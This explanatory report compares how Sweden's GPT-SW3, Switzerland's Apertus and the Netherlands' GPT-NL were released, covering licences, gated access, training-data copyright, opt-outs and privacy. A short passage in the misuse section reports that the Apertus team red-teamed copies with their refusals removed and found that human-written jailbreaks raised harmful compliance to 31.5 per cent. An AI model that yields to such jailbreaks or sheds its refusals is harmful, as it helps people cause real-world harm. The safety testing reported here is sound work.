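# How Switzerland, Sweden, the Netherlands and Norway release their publicly funded language models

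## What a model release consists of, and how Sweden opened GPT-SW3 in stages

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next word, which lets it write, translate and summarise. Switzerland, Sweden, the Netherlands and Norway have each put public money into models for their own languages, and the developers have released them on very different terms.

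A release has several parts, and a developer can publish one without the others. The weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and whoever has them can run and change the model. Outsiders can use the training data to check what went into the model and, with enough computing power, to train it again. The code shows how the developers cleaned the text and ran the training, and the documentation records their choices and tests. Intermediate versions saved during training let researchers trace when a model picked up a skill or a bias. A model has open weights if anyone may download them. A fully open model, such as Switzerland's later Apertus, also comes with its data (or the means to rebuild it), code and documentation, all under a permissive licence. Under gated access, people must apply, register or be approved before they get the weights.

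Open source is a stricter term than open weights. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open source, accepts only licences that do not exclude any person or field of activity. Its 2024 definition for AI also requires that anyone may use a system for any purpose without asking permission. A licence that bans certain uses of a model, such as giving medical advice, does not meet this requirement.

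Training also means copying other people's texts. The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of such copies. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works they have lawful access to for scientific research, and rights holders cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone mine lawfully accessible works for any purpose, unless the rights holder has opted out. For online material, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Both articles cover only copying, so a project may lawfully train on a corpus that it has no right to publish.

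### A model for the Nordic languages

AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, built GPT-SW3 with RISE, the Research Institutes of Sweden, and the media and language arm of WASP, a research programme funded by the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation. They started with a Swedish-only model of 3.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). AI Sweden offered this model to its partners through a web form in June 2022.

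The full family came next. *GPT-SW3* (Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues, 2023) describes models in six sizes, from 126 million to 40 billion parameters, trained on about 320 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Swedish, Norwegian, Danish, Icelandic, English and program code. No ready-made collection of Nordic text on that scale existed, so the team compiled the Nordic Pile, which came to 1.2 terabytes after cleaning. By volume, it is half Nordic text and 40 per cent English. Web crawls supplied the largest share, and the team added Wikipedia, books, articles, Swedish discussion forums and existing collections such as the Norwegian Colossal Corpus. Vinnova, the state innovation agency, funded the work, but the training ran on Berzelius, a supercomputer at Linköping University that the private Wallenberg foundation had donated.

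Ekgren and colleagues ask why anyone should build a Nordic model when the big companies' models already handle these languages reasonably well, and often better. They answer that by building their own, they could choose sources that represent the Nordic languages and cultures, document their design decisions, and use national computing resources. Perhaps most important to them, Nordic researchers would get full access to the weights of a model native to their languages, which no existing model offered.

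It is hard to tell from the paper whether GPT-SW3 represents the Nordic languages better. The team lacked suitable Swedish benchmarks, so they tested it in English, where the 40-billion-parameter version came first on 4 of 14 tests and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 came first on 8. The argument about access is stronger, but it holds only to the extent that people can get the weights.

### The restricted pre-release of January 2023

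At first, few people could get access to GPT-SW3. AI Sweden invited applications on 23 January 2023, and WASP (2023) announced three days later that every applicant would have to accept a licence and go through manual approval. Under an appendix to AI Sweden's *GPT-SW3 license*, applicants had to belong to a Nordic company, university or public body, give an email address at that organisation, and briefly describe what they wanted to try. Individuals also had to point to a recent work of their own, such as an article, some code or a blog. AI Sweden added approved applicants to a private repository on Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish their models. It reserved the right to decide doubtful applications case by case.

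The licence was adapted from the one BigScience, an international research collaboration, wrote for its multilingual model BLOOM. It listed thirteen forbidden uses. Some were already illegal, such as harming minors. Others restricted ordinary work: users could not give medical advice with the model, publish its text without saying that a machine had written it, or produce material for law enforcement or asylum decisions. Users had to pass these restrictions on to anyone they shared the model with, and tell AI Sweden who those people were. They also had to send feedback, which most licences leave voluntary. AI Sweden reserved a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but it is hard to see how it could have done so with weights on someone else's machine, so in practice it controlled use by choosing which applicants received the model.

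Ekgren and colleagues describe GPT-SW3 at this stage as restricted to research. That restriction came from AI Sweden's decisions about whom to give access. The licence has no clause against commercial use, and it expressly includes people who build the model into a chatbot or translator among its users.

In *GPT-SW3 Pre-release*, Gillblad (2023) named two dangers of releasing the models. People could use them to generate hateful, offensive or misleading text, and the models might contain sensitive information and biases from their training text. Gillblad also thought that the only way to understand such problems was to let people experiment on real tasks, so AI Sweden would share the models with those who promised to do no harm with them and to report what they learned. Similarly, in the release section of their paper, Ekgren and colleagues wrote that they wanted to share models and data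 safely but "as openly as possible", for reasons including transparency and replication. They called the restricted phase a compromise on the way to a completely open release.

The worry about misuse looks fairly weak on the team's own evidence. If the big companies' models often handled Swedish better, ChatGPT was an easier tool for anyone who wanted misleading Swedish text. However, OpenAI could filter and monitor ChatGPT, which nobody can do with downloaded weights. AI Sweden had also already let the public use GPT-SW3. From October 2022 to January 2023, visitors to an art exhibition in Stockholm held more than 7,000 conversations with Klara, a chatbot built on the model, although only through prompts that the team had written.

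Sensitive information seems the better reason for caution. The Nordic Pile holds about 66 gigabytes of Swedish conversational text, a language model can repeat passages from its training data, and released weights cannot be recalled. A trial with a limited group of known users is a reasonable way to check whether the model repeats sensitive text.

People were already using the word "open" loosely in this period. A table in the 2023 paper marks GPT-SW3 as open because people could download the weights. It marks Meta's LLaMA as not open, although Meta was also giving those weights to approved researchers.

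### The open release of November 2023

On 16 November 2023 AI Sweden dropped the approval step. Anyone could now download the models, modify them and build commercial products on them (Sahlgren 2023, *Open release of GPT-SW3*). The release included the base models and instruction-tuned versions, which had gone through a later, smaller stage of training to teach them to carry out requests.

Sahlgren says little about what AI Sweden learned from the ten months of restricted access. AI Sweden had wanted to find problems in the models' behaviour and keep the risk of misuse low. Based on feedback from users, it considered an open release "the natural next step". Sahlgren does not give the number of users, list any faults, or mention whether anyone had misused the models. The restricted phase may well have served its purpose, but outsiders learned very little from it, even though AI Sweden had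 made every applicant promise to share their findings.

The reasons for opening GPT-SW3 were mostly economic. Sahlgren expected wider access to speed up the use of AI in Sweden and the Nordic region, and thought the project had met its original research goal of producing a first language model for the Nordic languages. According to AI Sweden's news release, companies and public bodies wanted a model trained on Swedish text that they could adapt and run on their own hardware, with clear licence terms. They had trouble with existing models because of cloud-only access, vague licences and uncertainty about the training data. An authority with enough computing power could run GPT-SW3 without sending documents to a foreign cloud, but the model addressed the concerns about licences and training data less convincingly.

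AI Sweden wrote its own licence for the open release (AI Sweden, 2023) and replaced the old licence with it in the largest model's repository on 15 November, the day before the announcement (AI Sweden, 2023). Anyone in the world may use, modify and share the model free of charge, including for profit. Commercial users must credit AI Sweden, RISE and WASP, and anyone who distributes a modified version must describe the changes and keep the same licence.

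The conditions are less comfortable for a company that wants to build on the model:

- AI Sweden's host organisation, Lindholmen Science Park, may amend any term at its sole discretion, with 30 days' notice for substantial changes.
- It may end the agreement if a user breaks a term, and also to comply with a law or guideline or to preserve the model's safety. The user must then delete every copy.
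- Users promise to follow future norms and guidelines on AI in their jurisdiction, including ones that do not exist yet.
- Lindholmen Science Park's liability stops at €500 or whatever the user paid in the past year, whichever is less. For a free model that is nothing.

The restricted licence granted "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright permission, and the new one omits both words. On paper, an approved applicant in early 2023 therefore had a somewhat firmer right than the general public got in November. The difference may have been small in practice, because the old licence also let AI Sweden change the terms at 30 days' notice.

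AI Sweden also kept use-based restrictions in a separate document, the *GPT-SW3 Model Guidelines and Use Policies*. Users may not spread misinformation with the model, present its text as human writing, use it to practise medicine or law without the proper qualifications, or process personal information without consent and a legal right to do so. They must also stay within "Lawful AI" as an EU expert group's ethics guidelines define it "from time to time", so the forbidden uses can change even if AI Sweden doesn't revise its policy. Users who break the rules can lose their licence.

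WASP's *Open release of GPT-SW3* called these terms "open and permissive". The release was open in that the weights were available, but the terms do not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalogue of software licences, lists AI Sweden's licence under "Proprietary Free".

### How open GPT-SW3 is now

By July 2026, access to at least some of the models was restricted again. To use one of the smaller ones, AI Sweden's *gpt-sw3-1.3b-instruct*, visitors to its Hugging Face page must share their contact details, belong to a European university or research organisation, have an email address there, and agree to use the model for research only. AI Sweden handles requests once a week, and not at all from early July to mid-August. In June 2026 the hosting company Featherless also marked the largest model and one of the smallest as gated, in its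 listings *gpt-sw3-40b* (2023) and *gpt-sw3-356m* (2022).

Eligibility has widened since the 2023 trial from the Nordic countries to Europe, but companies and public authorities, which could apply then, now qualify only if they are research organisations. AI Sweden had cited the needs of companies and authorities when it opened the models. Yet in April 2026 its project page, *GPT-SW3*, still carried an invitation to "any individual, company, government agency, or organization" to build products with the model.

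On the model page, AI Sweden gives neither a reason nor a date for the change. Copyright is one possible explanation, since a limit to research bodies and research use would fit the conditions of Article 3, but that is a guess. The rights of people who downloaded the weights while they were open are unclear, because their licence let them sell products and pass the model on but also let Lindholmen Science Park rewrite those terms.

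AI Sweden did not release the Nordic Pile at either stage. The 2023 pre-release licence explicitly excluded the data, and the open licence covers only the model. Outsiders got a data sheet describing the sources. They could use it to collect some of those sources again, such as Wikipedia and the public web crawls, but they could not search the finished corpus for a particular book or a particular person's forum posts. AI Sweden's complaint about the unclear training data of other models therefore partly applies to its own.

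The release announcements do not explain the omission. Ekgren and colleagues mention that data protection law and copyright complicate collecting text for a small language, and both would complicate publishing it even more. *Analys och förberedelse för en bredare användning av Kungl. bibliotekets språkmodeller*, a report to the government by Sweden's national library, Kungliga biblioteket, notes that developers often cannot share training data with one another for legal and institutional reasons. The library had asked two outside experts about section 15 b of the Swedish Copyright Act, the Swedish version of Article 3, and both concluded that it allows the library to train language models of any type for research. Their conclusion covers training, at least by a research institution, but the section does not give anyone a right to distribute the texts.

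AI Sweden could keep using the Nordic Pile. It later trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 and a smaller text-analysis model on the corpus, according to its *Models & Resources*. Other Nordic developers who wanted to do the same had to start from the public sources.

The European Open Source AI Index, a database supported by the Dutch Research Council, provides an outside assessment, though it needs some correction. It divides openness into twelve criteria in three groups. Availability covers the data and weights of both the base model and the finished one, plus the training code. Documentation covers the code documentation, hardware, preprint, peer-reviewed paper, model card and data sheet. Access covers the licence. The editors rate each criterion as open, partial or closed and link to their evidence. Rating the criteria separately makes it harder for a developer to earn the label "open"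 by releasing only the weights.

In the European Open Source AI Index's *GPT-SW3* entry, the editors credit AI Sweden with public weights, an extensive description of the data and a good data sheet, and note that the Open Source Initiative has not approved the licence. For training code they point to NeMo, Nvidia's general training software, rather than the project's own scripts. They found no preprint, peer-reviewed paper or hardware information, but all three exist. The 2023 preprint reports that the team trained on 20 Berzelius nodes with eight Nvidia A100 chips each, and *GPT-SW3* (Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues, 2024) is a peer-reviewed version published at a computational linguistics conference. The entry therefore understates how well the models are documented, and overstates how available the weights are for the models that now have a gate.

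### What came after

AI Sweden did not build a larger GPT-SW3. In May 2024 it presented a new strategy of adapting other developers' open models to Swedish needs while working with European partners to build models from scratch. The joint work has since become its main focus. By November 2025 AI Sweden was taking part in four EU language-technology projects. Its *Unique language model expertise strengthens Swedish and European independence* calls OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 research institutions, companies and supercomputer centres, the most ambitious of the four.

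That consortium published its first model in 2026, on much more open terms than GPT-SW3. According to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, the release consists of the weights, intermediate versions, training data, code, training logs and test results, all under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no use-based restrictions. The data for the last phase of training was missing at launch, but the consortium promised to add it soon. The model was trained on about 10 trillion tokens in 35 languages, about thirty times as much text as GPT-SW3. But 80 per cent of the mix is English, mathematics and code, and all the other languages share the rest, so Swedish has a much smaller share than it had in GPT-SW3.

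A separate national project is moving away from openness. In February 2026 the government presented plans for a new Swedish model, SE.LLMA. WASP leads the project, and authors, book publishers and news companies supply edited text. According to WASP's *New initiative aims to give Sweden its own large-scale AI language model* (2026), the programme may contribute up to 40 million kronor, and the partners have committed to safeguarding copyright. NAISS (2026), the national supercomputing organisation whose staff also work on the project, distinguished it from the fully open models trained on freely available data that it supports elsewhere.

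Text lent by publishers can improve a Swedish model, but using it almost certainly rules out publishing the corpus. The remaining decision is whether to release the weights. Kungliga biblioteket has proposed a national principle for this situation: because the data often cannot move between organisations, publicly funded Swedish models should have open weights as far as possible, so that others can train them further without repeating the investment. WASP named no licence for the finished model in its announcement, and the library's principle might not apply to that model because much of the money comes from a private foundation.

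## Switzerland's Apertus: weights, data and code released together

Switzerland published nearly everything at once. Its two federal institutes of technology, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with CSCS, the national supercomputing centre, through the Swiss AI Initiative. They released it on 2 September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Both were trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly fifty times as many as GPT-SW3. According to EPFL's release announcement, *Apertus*, the text covers more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh, and about 40 per cent of it is not English. Swisscom (2025), the telecoms company that supports the project, gave the licence as Apache 2.0, which allows companies to build products on the model.

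### What the developers published

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, the project's technical report, describe a release with these parts:

- the weights of the base and instruction-tuned models in both sizes, with intermediate versions from the training run
- scripts that rebuild the pre-training data from public collections
- the code for pre-training, instruction tuning and testing, and the training logs
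- datasets that the team made itself, such as Romansh examples for instruction tuning and a set of questions about Switzerland
- the classifiers that picked out toxic text, and the books that the team planted in the training data to test memorisation

The team also reported what went wrong. For example, late in training it tried a faster number format but had to return to the old one when the model's errors jumped after about 300 billion tokens.

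Outsiders can rebuild the pre-training corpus from published instructions, but this means processing hundreds of terabytes of web text. A novelist could therefore check in principle whether Apertus trained on a particular book, but would need help from someone with enough computing resources. Even with that help, the novelist could not check the contents of Sweden's Nordic Pile. The OSAI Index, the European database that also rated GPT-SW3, lists Apertus weights from many stages of training and describes the code as well documented.

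Alongside the licence, the developers added an acceptable-use policy that users had to accept when downloading the model from Hugging Face. In *Apertus*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, participants discussed whether the model was still open source with this policy. One clause requires users to indemnify ETH Zurich and EPFL, meaning they must cover the cost of any claim that arises from their use of the model. Apache 2.0 does not require this of ordinary users. Participants pointed out that the policy is also easy to avoid, because people who get an unmodified copy from someone else under Apache 2.0 never have to agree to it.

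### Which reasons need full openness

Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, technical lead of Apertus, described the model as "built for the public good" and named transparency and legal compliance among its founding principles. Martin Jaggi, a professor at EPFL, wanted to give others a blueprint for a "trustworthy, sovereign, and inclusive" model. Thomas Schulthess, director of CSCS, expected Apertus to drive innovation and strengthen AI expertise in research, society and industry. According to the announcement, people can inspect any part of the training process and reproduce it.

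Sovereignty and industrial use require only the weights and a permissive licence. For instance, EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* reports that the canton of Ticino runs Apertus in-house to translate sensitive government documents without a commercial provider. The canton could do the same with any good model it can download.

Inspecting the model and proving compliance require the data and code, and some users care about these uses. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Swissinfo, the Swiss broadcaster's news site, that researchers need to know exactly which data went into a model and how the training worked (*One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). Full reproduction is a more theoretical benefit because few institutions could repeat the original run, which used up to 4,096 GPUs, the chips used for most AI training.

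### Retroactive opt-outs

A developer who publishes a data recipe also shows rights holders where to look for their work. The Swiss team used only publicly available collections, mainly of web pages, and took program code only under permissive licences. Most web pages are under copyright even though anyone can read them, so the team relied on excluding sites that had objected, as the EU's text and data mining exception requires. For Swiss law, Hernández-Cano and colleagues cite an assessment by David Rosenthal and Livio Veraldi of the law firm Vischer, who also advised the project.

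Website owners can object in robots.txt, a small file that tells automated crawlers which pages to leave alone. Most developers who respect these files apply them only as they stood when the crawler visited. If a newspaper blocked AI crawlers in 2023, its articles would still be in a copy of the web from 2019. The Swiss team applied the newer objections to the older copies:

1. It ranked websites by how much text they contributed to two large web collections, and took the top million English and the top million non-English domains.
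2. It fetched each site's robots.txt as of January 2025, where the site was still reachable, and looked for rules against known AI crawlers.
3. It removed the blocked content from all the web copies, which went back to 2013.

This cost the team an estimated 8 per cent of its English tokens and 4 per cent of its multilingual ones.

Rights holders can fairly object that the method treats the absence of an objection as permission. If a site had no robots.txt, or was too small for the ranking, its text stayed in. An author's website may block crawlers while other sites carrying the same text do not. But EU law also leaves it to rights holders to object, and the Swiss team honoured objections that came years after the copying. The team's figures make it harder for other developers to argue that respecting opt-outs would ruin their models. The 8 per cent probably understates the loss somewhat,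 since newspapers and other sites with carefully edited text have more reason than most to block crawlers.

### Personal data and memorised text

The privacy filter was much simpler. It replaced email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers with neutral markers, but did not search for names, home addresses or medical details. The team did not apply it to mathematical text or code because it produced too many false alarms there. A separate filter removed the 5 per cent of documents that looked most toxic in each of nine languages.

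For whatever remained, the team tried to keep the model from learning passages by heart. In ordinary pre-training a model gets a penalty for each token it predicts badly. Apertus trained with a variant called the Goldfish loss, which skips about one token in fifty:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{L} G_i \,\log P_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $L$ tokens and $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to it given the tokens before it. $G_i$ is 1 if the token counts toward the loss and 0 if training skips it, and $|G|$ is the number of tokens that count. A fixed calculation on the 50 tokens before each token determines whether it is skipped, so the same passage has the same gaps every time it appears. The model is not trained to predict the tokens at those gaps, so if it starts to reproduce the passage, its output tends to drift away from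 the original.

To test this, the team planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, between 1 and 128 times each in the training data. It then gave the model the start of a passage and scored how much the next 500 tokens overlapped with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was about 0.18 regardless of how often the passage appeared in the training data, the same as for books that weren't in it. Repetitive output could also have lowered the scores, so the team repeated the test with settings that produce more varied text, and the scores stayed the same.

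The exceptions were 22 of 10,672 probes, which scored 0.7 or more. All 22 came from famous works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. The web has many copies of these texts with slightly different line breaks and spacing. These differences change the calculation and move the gaps, so the model can learn from one copy what it missed in another. A news agency story on hundreds of websites could well have the same problem, but the team tested only old books.

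The results are strong evidence against word-for-word copying of most texts, which matters for copyright. They are weaker evidence on privacy, because a model can learn where someone works from ten differently worded pages without memorising any of them.

### Deletion requests after the release

If someone asks the developers to delete personal information, the developers can change their own copy of the model but not copies that other people have downloaded.

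The team first planned to solve this with an output filter. Under the use policy for the first version, it would regularly publish a file of hash values, short codes computed from the information people had asked it to delete. Anyone running Apertus could check the model's output against the codes and block matches. The model's download page, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus 70B 2509*, strongly advises users to apply the filter every six months, but the developers have not supplied one.

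With Apertus 1.5, in July 2026, the developers changed their method. They now aim to handle requests by updating their data filters and releasing new weights at least twice a year, and they ask users to replace their copies each time (Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*). This method has a weakness that they do not mention there. Because they made version 1.5 by training version 1.0 further, removing a page from the new training data does not remove what the model already learned from it. Training a new model from scratch without the page would solve this, but only for users who then gave up their old copy.

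The download terms also changed with version 1.5. Users must log in to Hugging Face, accept the licence and a new use policy, and share their email address and username. This is a mild form of gated access, since users only have to accept the conditions, whereas AI Sweden judged every applicant. *Apertus 1.5*, the second technical report (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), explains that the gate records each user's consent to the policy and lets the team send out updates. The updates are useful for deletion requests, at least for people who downloaded the model directly.

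### What Apertus 1.5 changed

The new version, which CSCS (2026) dates to 24 July, processes images and audio as well as text, handles inputs four times as long, and has an optional mode in which it reasons before answering. The team trained the smaller model on another 4 trillion tokens and the larger one on 2 trillion more. The team again published the weights, intermediate versions, code and a full list of the training datasets, along with the data for instruction tuning.

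Opt-outs were harder to apply to images. Some image collections record the page on which each picture appeared, so the team could filter them with its list of blocked sites. Others record only the address of the server that stores the picture, which reveals little about who owns the picture, and the team noted that it could not filter these collections. For one large collection, keeping only images from sites whose robots.txt the team had checked would have meant discarding about 96 per cent of them. Excluding only images from sites known to have opted out removed about 2 per cent. The claim that Apertus respects opt-outs is therefore weaker for images than for text.

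The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In its assessment *Apertus v1.5* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin gave the Swiss summary a C for transparency and a C+ for usefulness, mainly because the developers declared that they had used crawlers but gave no details. The sections on public datasets and data processing got full marks. The lab graded only this summary, and the project has published much more about its data elsewhere.

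### Performance

Xu and colleagues tested the larger model against other models that anyone can download, with the reasoning mode switched off for all of them. OLMo 3.1, from the American institute AI2, is also fully open. Llama, Gemma and Qwen, from Meta, Google and Alibaba, have open weights only. The scores are percentages:

| Test | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B |
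|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 87.6 | 90.5 | 89.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.2 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 34.4 | 64.0 | 79.6 | 75.0 | 96.4 | 89.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 85.0 | 92.0 | 96.2 |
| Knowledge in many languages (Global-MMLU) | 62.9 | 66.5 | 65.0 | 77.7 | 84.7 | 83.0 |
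| Questions about Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 74.2 | 77.8 | 74.3 |

Apertus improved a lot in ten months, but Gemma and Qwen models with less than half as many parameters beat the larger Apertus on every test here, including knowledge of Switzerland. The smaller Apertus does better for its size. It scored 87.1 on following instructions, compared with 84.3 for Qwen's 9-billion-parameter model.

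Within weeks of the first release, some users called Apertus "unusable", Swissinfo reported, and an engineer at Artificialy, a Ticino company that builds services on it, put that version about two years behind the best American models. The Zurich agency Liip found version 1.5 clearly better but has not yet used Apertus for clients, partly because its answers stray too far from the sources it is given. Schlag replies that the project is not trying to compete with the leading companies and wants to offer a model that organisations can trust and build on. That is a fair answer for some jobs, such as translation between Switzerland's national languages, for which Artificialy often prefers Apertus, though the company has a business interest in saying so.

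Openness probably does reduce performance somewhat, as Teo thinks, because a fully open project has to leave out some data, but it doesn't look like the main cause of Apertus's weaker results. OLMo is also fully open, and it scores more than 15 points higher than Apertus in mathematics and programming. Apertus's mathematics score also nearly doubled under the same data rules. Hernández-Cano and colleagues had attributed the weak early score partly to the lack of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards correct answers, and the team added it for version 1.5. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the opt-outs, because the models differ in many other ways.

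### Misuse

AI Sweden had restricted GPT-SW3 partly for fear of misuse, but the Swiss team assumed from the start that it could not control how people used the weights. Anyone can train a downloaded model to stop refusing harmful requests, so Hernández-Cano and colleagues did not try to make Apertus resist jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training) and left that protection to whoever runs it. Before the release, they tested by hand whether the model would help with weapons, medical disinformation or propaganda in small languages, and found nothing that justified a delay.

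For version 1.5, Xu and colleagues also tested copies with the refusals removed, and gave outside evaluators access to them. This is the right test for open weights, because it uses the kind of model a determined attacker would have. The detailed report is available only on request, since the test criteria could help such an attacker. On a standard test, the smaller released model complied with 1.3 per cent of plainly harmful requests, but with 31.5 per cent when the request came with a jailbreak written by a person.

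Xu and colleagues consider the model's limited ability the main defence against malicious use. That is fairly convincing for now, because Gemma and Qwen are stronger and also free to download, but the defence weakens as Apertus improves. It may already fail for small languages. The first Apertus translated into and out of Romansh better than Llama 3.3 did, and a model that writes well in a language few others handle could also produce propaganda in it.

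### The cost to the public

CSCS put more than 10 million GPU hours into Apertus and related models, and the ETH Board, which oversees the federal institutes, added funding. Apertus takes up a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources for AI, and Oleg Lavrovsky, its community lead, acknowledged to Swissinfo that people disagree about this. Computing time is scarce within the project too, so Xu and colleagues trained the larger 1.5 model on half the planned number of tokens to free up capacity for its successor.

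Openness is part of the answer, since others can reuse what Swiss taxpayers have paid for. After a year Apertus had more than four million downloads. Downloads are a poor measure of actual use, but Lavrovsky also knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred derived versions. Switzerland may not have needed to train a model from scratch. AI Sweden decided in 2024 to adapt other developers' models, and that might have been enough for a translation service like Ticino's. The strongest reasons for training from scratch are that some users need to know what is in the training data and that Swiss researchers gained expertise.

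Countries can also share the cost of training a model. The OpenEuroLLM consortium trained Prelude on 1,024 GPUs of the Leonardo supercomputer in Italy. It published intermediate versions during training so that outsiders could study the model as it developed.

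## The Netherlands' GPT-NL: weights under a controlled licence

Three Dutch organisations promised an "open" national model, GPT-NL, two weeks before AI Sweden opened GPT-SW3 to everyone. TNO, the public institute for applied research, would build it with the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI) and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy pledged €13.5 million. In TNO's *The Netherlands starts realisation GPT-NL, its own open AI-language model* (2023), the partners promised transparent and verifiable AI that researchers and governments could use. The trade publication Computable reported that everyone would be able to see how the software worked.

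The partners have kept part of that promise. The project page, TNO's *GPT‑NL*, lists the present terms as open source code, detailed information about the dataset, and weights under a controlled licence. People have to request the weights. In 2023 TNO described a facility open to partners who contribute data or build applications, and did not promise that anyone could download the model. That description is closer to the present arrangement than the word "open" suggests.

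Non-commercial researchers are supposed to get the model for free, while companies pay, according to UKB (2026), the consortium of Dutch university libraries and the national library. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) reported that TNO had not set a market price and that the first customers were paying for pilot studies of three to six months. Their payments covered staff hours, a licence and an optional community fee.

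In February 2026, TNO expected a wider release in the second half of the year, for researchers as well as companies (*De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL*, a 2026 progress report). As of 25 November, TNO had not announced this release on its project page. The researchers who were to get GPT-NL for free still seem to be waiting for it, three years after GPT-NL was announced.

### Only text with permission

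GPT-NL's data policy is stricter than the law requires. The team could have used public web pages whose owners had not opted out, much as the Swiss did for Apertus. Instead, it accepts only text that is in the public domain, carries a suitable open licence, comes from a public body, or is covered by an agreement with the rights holder. Project slides in Marketing OGZ's *GPT-NL* (2025) show that the team excludes works without a licence, works whose licence forbids commercial use or adaptation, and text generated by other language models.

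In *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues mention curated material from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. These pages presumably have an open licence. The team left out most of the web, where permission is missing, but the common summary of this policy as "no open web" is not quite right.

The GPT-NL team also left out Wikipedia, although anyone may reuse its text if they publish adaptations under the same terms. The team worried that this share-alike clause might force it to release the trained model openly. In *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026), Paul Keller of the think tank Open Future considers this almost certainly wrong, because the clause does not apply to model weights. If Keller is right, the team gave up some of the best free Dutch text unnecessarily. Either way, the worry arose only because TNO wanted to keep control of the weights, so the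 controlled licence reduced the model's training data.

The strict policy lets the team publish most of the data it collected. The public corpus holds 36 billion tokens of Dutch that no other model's training corpus contained, plus about 207 billion tokens of English, 232 billion of code and 48 billion of German and Danish. Together these make up about 523 billion of the roughly 540 billion tokens in the training set. Other developers can get the text itself, whereas Apertus comes with scripts for rebuilding its corpus. TNO planned to publish only metadata (descriptions of the texts) for the copyrighted remainder, which is small overall but probably makes up more than a third of the Dutch text.

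The team was also strict about personal data. It removed email addresses and phone numbers, built filters for information about public figures, and published its assessment of the privacy risks. Some filters were too strict and removed text by mistake. According to Privacy First's *GPT-NL* (2026), the team was tempted to relax its principles, since more data often means better performance, but never seriously discussed lowering the privacy standard. Privacy First, a Dutch campaign group, had given the project an award, so this is a friendly account.

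Permission can be hard to get even from institutions that support the project. The national library, KB, could supply old Dutch texts because their copyright had expired. Theses in university repositories were harder to supply. Their authors had a right to opt out of text and data mining, but UKB pointed out that the universities had never offered them that choice or helped them use it. For future theses, the universities would first have to change their doctoral regulations and their licence agreements with students and doctoral candidates.

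### The agreement with the news publishers

The most valuable copyrighted material came from newspapers. In July 2025 TNO announced an agreement with NDP Nieuwsmedia, the trade association of private news publishers, whose members include DPG Media and Mediahuis. These publishers and the news agency ANP contributed more than 20 billion tokens (TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025)). TNO calls this the world's first agreement between an AI project and all of a country's commercial news publishers.

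The project pays publishers nothing in advance because it could not afford the millions of euros that licensing the data up front would have cost. Instead, half of the net revenue from commercial licences goes to the data providers, and the other half pays for continuing GPT-NL. Providers can take their share in money or use it towards access to the model.

If TNO earned €1 million in net licence revenue in one year, the data providers would share €500,000. A publisher whose share under the formula was a tenth would receive €50,000. If no company bought a licence, the publisher would receive nothing, even though its archive had already been used to train the model. Norway's publishers, by contrast, get a fixed yearly payment.

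The Auteursbond, the Dutch authors' union, says it is still unclear whether the journalists who wrote the articles will get any of this money. More broadly, Keller argues that only large, organised rights holders can negotiate such a deal, which leaves out most individual writers. He would prefer a levy on all commercial models trained on public text, which would also apply to developers who would never sign a voluntary agreement. Publishers have so far opposed such levies because they would lose the right to refuse use of their work.

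If a provider leaves, its articles stay in the weights of any version already trained on them. TNO first planned to let providers come and go freely, but dropped the plan because it would have had to retrain the model continually and get every customer to install the latest version. The team says it wants to avoid a "Hotel California" that nobody can leave, and the progress report describes two alternatives. Either TNO takes measures to keep the provider's content out of the model's output, or the provider keeps receiving compensation until a new version comes out.

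### Why TNO controls the weights

TNO explains on the project page that it wants to know who uses GPT-NL so that it can tell them about updates, for example after someone has opted out. This does not require much control, since the Swiss team pursues the same aim for Apertus 1.5 with a simple login gate. A stricter licence could in principle oblige customers to delete an old version, whereas the Swiss can only ask. But TNO will not retrain the model for individual requests, so it will probably have few such updates to announce.

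A better reason for the controlled licence is financial. Computer Weekly reported that the subsidy conditions require the project to recover its running costs, so TNO could not decide on its own to give everything away. However, the Dutch government chose those conditions, and Switzerland financed Apertus without them. TNO, which is already working on a hosted version, could perhaps also recover some costs from open weights by charging for hosting and support.

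The publisher agreement is the strongest reason for the controlled licence, because the revenue share depends on customers paying for the model. If any company could download GPT-NL under Apache 2.0, few would buy a licence, and half of the proceeds would be worth little. The publishers also worried about how their articles would be used once they were in a model. Other developers had already scraped their work without permission and used it to generate news that readers get almost for free.

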